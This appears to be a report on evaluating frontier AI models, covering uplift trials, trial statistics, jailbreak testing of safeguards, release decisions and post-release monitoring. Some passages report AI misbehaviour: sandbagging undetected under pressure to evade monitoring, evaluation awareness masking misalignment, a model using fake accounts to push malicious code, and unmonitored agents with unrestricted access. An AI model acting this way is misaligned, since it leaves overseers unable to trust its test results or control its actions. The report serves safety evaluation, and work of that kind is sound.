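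The control group should have the tools that people would otherwise use, which here meant the internet without AI. Excluding AI is hard now that search engines show AI summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network, and only 4 of the 76 people in the control group later reported using AI.

If people in the control group secretly use the model, the measured uplift will be too small. Suppose 5% of people succeed without the model and 15% succeed with it. If a fifth of the control group secretly use it, 7% of that group will succeed, and the measured uplift will be 8 percentage points instead of 10.

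As AI becomes an everyday tool, a control group without AI represents fewer real people. A government deciding about one new model could instead give the control group older models. This would measure how much help the new model adds, but not how much help AI gives in total.

Random assignment prevents other differences between the groups from biasing the result, as could happen if more capable people chose to use AI. An independent statistician assigned 77 participants to the group with models and 76 to the control group, using a public source of random numbers that nobody on the team could manipulate. The groups worked in separate rooms, which made it harder for them to share advice. Amazon's study describes balancing its groups by experience with language models but does not describe random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

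Test tasks have to be realistic without creating a new danger. Participants in the biology trial attempted five laboratory tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

Testers should fix the main outcome in advance, so that they can't pick whichever measure looks best. In the biology trial, the main outcome was completing all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. This mattered because the team lowered the pass mark for one task after the sessions had ended. The participants knew whether they had a model, and their expectations may have affected how hard they tried.

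The model can change during a study, a problem that Paskov and colleagues rate among those most specific to AI. Kelly and colleagues recommend in their guidelines that researchers use the same version throughout. Participants in the biology trial instead received new models as they came out, including GPT-5 in August. This is closer to how people use AI, but the result can't be attributed to any one model.

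The main analysis should count all participants in the group they were assigned to, even if they drop out. Suppose having a model encourages struggling participants to stay, while similar people in the control group leave. Comparing only those who finish would make the model look less helpful than it was. In the biology trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, and Hong and colleagues kept them all in the main analysis.

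### How many people a trial needs

The number of participants depends mainly on the smallest rise in success worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the calculation is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ is the rate with it. To detect a rise from 5% to 15%, a trial needs 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.01, or about 140 people in each group.

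Kelly and colleagues recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect. This reduces false alarms but requires more participants.

| Rise in success | People per group, 5% level | People per group, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 730 |
| 5% to 15% | 140 | 230 |
| 5% to 25% | 46 | 78 |

Most studies are smaller than this. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants, or 55 per group if split equally. A trial of that size would detect a tripling of the success rate, from 5% to 15%, only a little over 40% of the time.

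Suppose 3 of 55 people succeed without the model and 6 of 55 with it. The difference is about 5 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so it is not statistically significant. The true effect could be anything from a drop of about 5 points to a rise of about 16. The trial gives good evidence that the model doesn't raise success by 30 points, but it doesn't rule out a smaller uplift. Anyone who reports a null result should therefore include this range.

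Even a carefully planned trial can turn out too small. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. A separate survey of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were far lower in both groups.

### What completed trials have found

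In the biology trial, 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The 95% interval for the effect runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. An increase of 20 percentage points is therefore very unlikely, but a doubling of the low success rate is still possible. Active Site, which ran the trial, interprets the result similarly in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, saying that it gives some confidence that there was no large effect.

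Other results suggest that the models helped a little. On one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers recorded. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

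*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, suggests that a lack of practical skills that text can't teach only partly explains the result. It looked at one core task that began with choosing materials, a step participants could do on a computer. The original study had recorded 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, but only 29 used the right materials and method in their last attempt, of whom 12 succeeded.

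The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the original figures implied. The models in the trial often gave wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The trial is still good evidence about AI in mid-2025 but weak evidence about today's models.

Studies without laboratory work have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with AI models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison.

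But the models often scored higher on their own than the novices did when using them, so a benchmark may overstate what a beginner will achieve with a model. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only 57 participants, and ten of them alternated between the two conditions in a fixed rather than random order.

AISI found a similar effect when non-experts wrote laboratory protocols. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model as with the internet alone. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have. AISI also reports that novices who used a model more during experiments were more likely to succeed. The model may not be the reason, because the keenest participants may both use it more and work harder. Hong and colleagues found no link between model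 use and success in the one task they checked.

UK AISI commissioned RAND to run a newer trial, which tested hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of different skill levels attempted three simulated attacks, half of them with AI and half without. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant.

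On the easiest attack, access to AI raised completion by 18 points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. AI helped most on the first questions, which suggests that it helped beginners start more than it helped them finish. As in biology, a test that records only complete success can miss this kind of help. But if nearly everyone fails at a later stage, helping more people start may not lead to many more successful attacks.

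Amazon's study measured two kinds of help. It compared plans that people wrote with the model from the start to plans written without it, and it had some people write a plan without the model and then revise it with the model. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and worth at least 10% of the scoring scale. The two comparisons sometimes gave opposite results, so a study that used only one could be misleading. The main weakness is that experts had to estimate whether the plans would work, because nobody could safely carry them out.

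### Measuring the strength of safeguards

A model that gives a lot of uplift is less dangerous if its safeguards reliably stop people from getting that help. Expert testers check the safeguards by posing as attackers and trying to get answers that the developer prohibits. A few blunt requests are not enough to test the safeguards, as CAISI found when it evaluated GLM-5.2.

AISI looks for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of prohibited requests. An attack may make a model comply but worsen its answers, so their accuracy matters too. AISI's attacks obtained answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI measures the strength of safeguards by the time and skill the testers needed to find the attack.

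AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the time of its report, which covers models released up to October 2025. But some systems were becoming harder to jailbreak. AISI measured the effort needed to get help with biological misuse from two leading models released six months apart. The first took an expert 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

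This is real progress, but the comparison involves only two models in one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI found large differences elsewhere:

| What differed | What AISI found |
|---|---|
| Developer | Some recent models failed against simple, widely known attacks, while others took specialists many hours |
| Type of request | The same model was often much easier to attack on subjects other than biological misuse |
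| Access to weights | Open-weight models were quick to attack, and their developers could not repair copies that people had already downloaded |

More capable models did not necessarily have stronger safeguards. In data from a public competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences and which models they choose to protect.

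The number of hours needed to find an attack also depends on who does the testing. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. But if an expert publishes an attack, a novice may need only minutes to copy it, so the time to find the first attack is a poor guide to how long the protection will last.

Failing to find an attack is also weak evidence that the safeguards are secure. Suppose a team needs an average of 20 hours to find one, with the same chance of success in each hour. The team would still find nothing in a 20-hour test about 37% of the time. The developer could fairly say that the model withstood 20 hours of expert work, but not that nobody can get past its safeguards.

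Trials with people show how safeguards affect ordinary users. In the RAND hacking trial, refusals slowed participants down. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups. In the computer-based biology study, Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed. The laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges, so its result is closer to what someone might gain after getting past those classifiers.

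Uplift and the chance of getting past the safeguards can both depend on a user's skill, so testers can't simply multiply the two. The people most able to defeat the safeguards may be too skilled to gain much from the model. The safeguards may stop the novices who would gain most, until someone publishes an attack that they can copy. The most direct way to measure the combined effect is to run a trial with the safeguards on and let participants use attacks that are already public.

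Safeguard tests can also show whether a fix worked. After finding uplift in the radiological plans, Amazon trained the model on examples of the problem and updated its content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds in a follow-up test. An outside team would have given stronger evidence, because Amazon was judging its own model and fix.

### Trials take longer than model releases allow

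Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Even the 30-day window in the American scheme is shorter than the eight weeks of laboratory work in the biology trial. According to METR, four people spent more than a year preparing and running the trial, at a cost of $1.9 million. Developers released four new frontier models while the trial was under way.

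The hacking trial had the same problem. It ended in January 2026, and RAND published the results on 28 May. By then UK AISI had measured some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability, in models that the participants never used. The trial's finding of limited uplift was therefore already out of date for the strongest models.

One of the biology trial's senior authors, writing for METR, proposes running large trials about every six months, regardless of when models are released. Benchmarks would still cover each new model, and the trials would show how well benchmark scores predict the help people actually get. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so letting participants use an additional model is cheap. But measuring each model's uplift separately would require another group of perhaps 140 participants.

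This plan works only if developers can act on a late result. They can with a hosted model, though its protection may have been weaker for several months by then. For open-weight models, the evidence has to come before release, even if that delays the release.

Shorter studies can provide evidence sooner. Participants in Amazon's study spent one or two days on their plans, and the company had the results in time to change the model before release. But success on paper may not carry over to practical work. The large gains in computer-based biology and the small ones in the laboratory suggest that the difference can be considerable.

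Developers could also learn from a phased rollout by comparing people who get a model early with those still waiting, an approach Paskov and colleagues list among the possible solutions. This could work well for measuring effects on office work or programming, but it is unsuitable for weapons because the comparison would depend on people attempting the dangerous task.

Testers can also reuse the conversations from an old trial by giving a new model the questions that novices asked and having experts check the answers. The work of Rodriguez and colleagues shows the value of this, since it revealed both the old models' mistakes and the improvement since. But a novice who gets a better answer will usually ask a different next question, so old conversations can't show how a whole project would turn out.

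Good safeguards take months to develop, so METR advises developers to start before a trial shows that they are needed, and to practise using them early. Developers would then also learn how often the safeguards block legitimate scientific questions, and could reduce this before the protection is urgently needed.

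## Reporting results and deciding on release

Deciding whether to release a model takes more than benchmark scores, uplift trials and attacks on safeguards. Someone also has to decide which results would be too dangerous, explain how the tests relate to real-world harm, and have the authority to act.

### From a score to a decision

AISI described the ideal process in 2024 and called it a long-term aim. An institute first maps the ways a model could lead to serious harm, which is known as risk modelling. It then chooses capability thresholds, such as an ability that would remove a barrier now holding attackers back, and states before testing which results would cross each one. Setting the thresholds in advance stops people from choosing ones that give the answer they want.

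Suppose an agency decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can succeed in at least half of its simulated break-ins. If the agency compared the score directly with 50%, a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would score below 50% nearly half the time. With 100 independent attempts, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the agency should clear a model only if it scores 40% or less. If attackers could plausibly raise the success rate by 10 points with a better setup, the limit should drop to 30%.

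Because of this caution, a model with a true rate of 35% would fail the test more than 80% of the time, even though it would stay below 50% with the attackers' better setup. More attempts make such failures less likely. With 1,000 attempts, the limit rises to 37%, and the same model would pass about nine times out of ten.

To connect simulated break-ins to real damage, the agency also has to say who would use the model, what they would target, and whether defenders would notice. AISI warns that a low score in one area of hacking is weak evidence about others, because performance varies greatly between them. When a realistic test would be too dangerous, testers have to use a substitute and check with experts that it is a good one.

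Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a much longer argument of this kind about misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if it had.

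An argument with several parts is much stronger if the parts don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests miss a dangerous ability and a 10% chance that they miss a harmful tendency. The chance of both errors is 1% if they are independent, but could be as high as 10% if they have a common cause. Evaluation awareness could be such a cause, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its argument.

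### Who can stop a release

| Body | How it uses results | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Compares them with its own thresholds and weighs risks against benefits | Yes |
| UK AISI | Reports its findings to the developer and advises the government | No |
| CAISI | Reports its findings to the developer and other agencies, and publishes some | No, though other parts of the US government have restricted releases |
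| European Commission | Checks whether the developer complies with the AI Act | Yes, within the EU, but developers don't need its approval beforehand |
| METR and other independent testers | Advise the developer and publish reviews | No |

The developer usually decides whether to release a model. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on weighing risks against benefits and on deployment decisions. In August, Anthropic said it did not plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Because an internal model can still cause harm, Anthropic also reviews models before it deploys them internally.

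A developer can change its own rules. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, dropped the company's commitments to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

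The August report also lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold, for example if it measures the wrong thing. But the revision may also allow the release of a model that would have exceeded the old threshold. Developers could settle doubts about a revision by reporting results against both versions.

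The EU's Code of Practice limits this freedom for the developers who sign it. They agree to define in advance how much risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and not to proceed with a model that exceeds it. Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter also sets three requirements for evaluations, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science:

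- **Internal validity:** the result is true of the test itself and doesn't come from a fault such as a broken tool or a leaked answer.
- **External validity:** the result also holds in the real world.
- **Reproducibility:** someone who repeats the test under the same conditions gets a consistent result.

A test can meet one requirement and fail another. For example, an exercise on an undefended mock network may be reproducible but have little external validity. The Code leaves the first judgement on release to the developer, but under the AI Act the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

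Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the American system for vetting models has little influence over what happens to them. This is true of CAISI, which can't block a release, but the government has other ways to stop one. In June 2026 it used export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Because the government's testing framework is secret, outsiders can't tell how much test results influence such decisions.

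### What a usable report contains

Anyone who has to act on an evaluation needs to know what question it was meant to answer, which version of the model the testers used, what access they had, how they set up the test and how uncertain the result is. They also need to know about any cheating, the limits of the conclusion, and what the testers left out. The table compares a few of the tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra with a few in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. A system card is the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests.

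| Item | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | CAISI on GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model exceed its authority when a task is difficult or impossible? | How capable is the model compared with American ones, and how strong are its safeguards? |
| Version and access | OpenAI's own model | Open weights, tested after release |
| Setup | Tasks that tempt an agent to go beyond its authorised target | For PortBench, an Inspect scaffold and one million weighted tokens |
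| Result and uncertainty | No violations, with a warning that this doesn't establish reliability | 41.7% on PortBench, plus or minus 4.5 points |
| Signs of gaming | The model could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring | CAISI used a private benchmark to reduce the risk of leaked answers |
| What outsiders can't check | Results that depend on OpenAI's internal access | PortBench's items |

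CAISI's numbers are easier to interpret, partly because a program can score software tasks, while OpenAI's report covers behaviour that outsiders would struggle to test. The number of runs matters especially when a test finds no violations. If a model breaks its limits in none of 50 independent runs, its true rate of violations could still be as high as about 6%. With none in 500 runs, it could be as high as about 0.6%.

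Readers also need to know whether a different analysis would have changed the result. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, includes a section of robustness checks. Its appendices cover how METR estimated task difficulty and how well the time horizon method worked.

Testers can often describe an omission without revealing the secret, and a description gives readers much more information than a blacked-out paragraph would. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

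Developers should also report failures in their safeguards. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safety classifiers and revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk as a result. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other disclosures, including a case in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for publishing information it did not have to. Such disclosures make a company look worse than a rival that says nothing, which is a reason to require them from every developer.

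### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long and covers the company's models up to 15 July 2026. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It then had METR review that part of the report.

METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments, but these did not affect its conclusions.

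METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

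Given these criticisms, the conclusion depends heavily on the models' limited capability. If the tests can't rule out misalignment and the monitoring might miss it, the main remaining reason to expect no catastrophe is that the models can't yet cause one.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had relied partly on limited capabilities a year earlier. It covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote as practice for duties that the company's safety policy might later impose. The report rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible.

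The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models improve, and it depends on tests that can still measure the improvement. Anthropic said its most concrete tests of automated AI research had begun to saturate, according to Webull. The company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and that its models had not reached the threshold for additional safeguards. It was less confident about this than in earlier reports.

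METR examined that judgement separately in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. This time it had a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both findings can be true, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But if the models had already crossed the threshold, the warning came later than it should have.

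A developer can also reach the right conclusion without showing why it is right. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe. Part of its evidence was a staff survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

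METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because later evidence, including its own evaluations, suggested that the model could not do the research in important fields. If METR had reported only that it agreed, readers would not have learned about a serious weakness in the report.

### Publishing results or keeping them secret

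On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order on testing frontier models, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the order. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

There is some official evidence of the dispute. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd's office released a letter in which the Republican senator asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). But the letter cites the Journal's story, so it doesn't independently confirm the instruction (Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

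CAISI continued to publish some assessments. It released its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, first results on Kimi K3 with UK AISI later that month, and an assessment of GLM-5.3 in September. All three covered Chinese models and included American models mainly for comparison. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the restriction may apply mostly to American models. If so, the public would learn how far Chinese models trail American ones, but much less about the problems CAISI finds in American models.

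Senator Budd argued that public findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He also supported the National Security Agency's role in testing. Openness is compatible with that role, because an agency can keep its attack methods classified and still publish a model's overall result, the uncertainty in that result and the main limits of the test.

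Developers can also restrict what evaluators publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

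Greater access doesn't solve this problem. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic also said it would have no veto over METR's published risk analysis. This makes METR's verdicts more independent. But if a company can still redact the evidence behind a verdict, readers have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

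*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, says this would let companies copy each other's safety practices, allow scientists outside the industry to contribute, and make it easier to spot evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the companies.

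The first of these benefits conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, because details that help a competitor copy a method may also help it build more powerful models. That is a reasonable case for withholding details about how the company speeds up research, but a weaker one for withholding how often its monitoring missed harmful behaviour, since a rival that learns from those failures would probably become safer. Some details of the failures could help an attacker avoid detection, but error rates and a general description would usually reveal much less.

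### Can an evaluation show that a model is safe?

Cotra argues that most current safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may show only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Even predictions a few months ahead are uncertain, because AI that helps to improve itself could quickly become much more capable.

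A test result can have very different explanations. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when UK AISI repeated the scenario from its July 2026 incident. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement should carry over to real use if it comes from training, but may not if it comes from awareness of being tested.

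The argument for relying on evaluations is that developers have to decide with the evidence they have, and that a narrow claim needs less evidence than a broad one. If capable testers give a model good tools and a large budget and it still can't complete the steps a particular catastrophe would require, that is real evidence that this version can't cause it. METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning several times but still agreed that the risk was low.

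Experience with a released model can add to this evidence. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found some of the company's supporting claims weak, but was partly reassured by weeks of use without major incidents. The value of such a record depends on how well the company can detect incidents, and Anthropic did not find the January 2026 incident until August.

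The sceptics are therefore right to doubt any general claim that a frontier model is safe. But a developer can sometimes justify a narrower claim, such as that a particular version, with its current tools and safeguards, has a low risk of causing a particular kind of catastrophe.

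## Testing and monitoring after release

A release decision relies on tests of one version of a model, with particular tools and a particular budget. All of these can change within weeks, and people soon use the model in ways that nobody tested.

### Why a result goes out of date

A model that failed a task before release may complete it once outsiders build a better scaffold, connect it to new tools or spend more on each attempt.

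Companies also change models without renaming them. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints (the addresses software uses to reach a model) at ten companies every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, although users expect an endpoint to keep serving the same model. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter two, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so some of the changes may have been harmless.

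Customers can also fine-tune a model for their own work. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites research showing that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training. Its own experiment trained two small open-weight models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, was set to reason before answering, its behaviour looked normal with 75% harmful advice, and the damage appeared only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A company that tests with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could miss such damage. Larger models may react differently.

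### Rerunning the same tests

The usual precaution is a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that shows whether something that used to work has stopped working. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends including core tasks and past failures in the suite, and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompts or the documents the model draws on change. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding a fresh set of requests at each update, because a fixed set can't cover new kinds of use.

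*RADE* also proposes a simple measure of drift:

drift = requests with a different outcome ÷ all requests

An outcome is the type of response, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. The measure doesn't show whether a change in outcome is good or bad, and it doesn't detect answers that have become wrong, so testers still have to score the answers.

Some test results differ by chance. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change to the service was responsible, but a single failure could also be ordinary variation. In a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cited in *A Calibrated Instrument*, repeated runs of the same version gave different results 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

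Testers can measure this noise by running the old version twice on the same requests. Suppose 20 of 500 requests (4%) have different outcomes in the two runs, and 45 (9%) have different outcomes after an update. The increase is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3, so the update probably changed the model's behaviour.

Testers next look at the direction of the changes. If the new version answers 30 requests that the old one refused, and refuses 15 that the old one answered, the refusal rate has fallen by 3 points, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points for this paired difference. If the 45 changes had split 23 to 22, the refusal rate would hardly have moved, even though the model treated 45 requests differently. Testers should therefore read the changed cases as well as compare the averages.

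They also have to check whether the test itself has changed, for example because someone replaced faulty questions or switched to a new grader. The best check is to run the old model on the revised test:

| | Old test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 82% | 78% |
| New version | Not run | 77% |

On the revised test, the new version of the model scored 77% and the old version scored 78%, a difference that could be chance. The old version had scored 82% on the original test, so 4 of the 5 points between 82% and 77% come from the change to the test.

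If the developer has withdrawn the old version, testers can regrade its saved answers with the new grader. This shows whether the grading has changed, but not whether the new questions are harder or easier. Testers can also keep an open-weight model on their own computers and run it each time with the same settings. If that model's score also falls, the test or the testing software has probably changed.

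As in an uplift study, a result of "no change" should come with its margin of error, since a margin of 2.6 points can't rule out a 2-point rise in dangerous answers. *A Calibrated Instrument* found that most of the noise came from the model rather than the AI judge, so asking more questions improved precision more than using a better judge would have. It also found that, in a preliminary run, an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of the seven had clearly shifted.

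Rerunning a large test suite every hour would be expensive, so Chauvin and colleagues use a cheaper test to detect changes in a model. They repeatedly send it the letter "x" and record the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compare the averages from two periods. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, they shuffle the responses between the periods many times and count how often the difference is at least as large.

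Checking a model hourly this way would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking it 100 algebra questions. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but finding out whether the model has become more dangerous takes a full test. It also works only where the service provides the probabilities. The researchers found that 23% of the endpoints they reached on OpenRouter, which connects users to many models, provided them.

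### Six kinds of monitoring

Regression tests cover only the problems their designers thought of. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report (AI 800-4), sets out a wider range of things to monitor. CAISI held three workshops in April and May 2025 with 33 federal officials, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium, and its staff reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments into six categories of monitoring and a list of problems, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers the same way.

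The table applies the six categories to a hospital that uses a model to copy drug doses from charts. The problems come from the NIST report, and the measurements are illustrative examples.

| Category | What the hospital could measure | A problem NIST found |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Share of charts with known doses that the model copies correctly each month | Real work often has no reliable answer key |
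| Operations | Share of requests that fail or take more than ten seconds | Logs are scattered across different systems |
| Human factors | How often nurses notice errors planted in practice charts | Researchers know little about how people and AI systems influence each other |
| Security | Share of malicious instructions hidden in test documents that the model follows | A model may behave differently when someone is monitoring it |
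| Compliance | Share of sampled patient records that staff handled according to privacy law | Rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Change in medication errors across all hospitals that use the system | Reports of single incidents can miss harm spread over thousands of people |

Human factors came up more in the workshop discussions than in the papers, while security came up more in the papers. Rao and colleagues suggest that this could mean researchers have neglected human factors, though it may also reflect who attended the workshop and which papers the team chose.

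Participants also said that in all six categories, trusted standards were lacking, monitoring was expensive, and companies had little incentive to share their findings. The report is a useful checklist, but it doesn't test any monitoring method or show which problem matters most. The workshops took place in spring 2025, before many of today's agents existed.

### Sampling real use and running field studies

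Logs of real conversations show what people ask for, but they are often private. According to Rao and colleagues, the law may forbid a company from sharing personal data from its logs without consent, and contracts with business customers may also prevent sharing. Removing names is not always enough to make logs anonymous, because times and details of activity can identify someone.

Companies often compromise by analysing the conversations internally and publishing only totals. Anthropic's Clio tool, for example, looks for broad patterns in how people use Claude. Its creators describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. The tool also can't reliably tell what a user intended, such as whether someone asking about a poison is writing a novel or planning to hurt someone.

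Reviewers usually can't read every conversation, so the choice of sample matters. Suppose a filter flags 10,000 of a million conversations as possibly harmful. Reviewers read 500 flagged conversations and find that 100 are harmful, which suggests about 2,000 among all those flagged. They also read 500 unflagged ones and find no harm, but the true rate among unflagged conversations could still be as high as about 0.6%, or nearly 6,000 conversations. The total could therefore be from about 2,000 to 8,000. Reading 5,000 unflagged conversations and finding no harm would reduce the upper estimate of missed cases to about 600.

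Logs don't show what happened after a conversation ended. To find out, researchers need field studies, in which they observe people using a system at work or compare places that have it with places that don't. The hospital could introduce its system on randomly chosen wards and compare medication errors there with those on other wards. Such studies are slow to start. One workshop participant complained that an organisation could take months to approve even studies exempt from the usual rules on research with people. By then, the developer may have updated the model.

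Developers can also pay outsiders who report a flaw, such as a way around the safeguards. These reward schemes can run all year and attract people with skills that the developer's staff lack. But the number of reports depends on how much the developer pays and how many people try, so a month with few reports is weak evidence that the model is secure. Outsiders also need to know where to send a report, and workshop participants said this was still unclear for problems with a model's behaviour.

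### Reporting incidents and preparing for them

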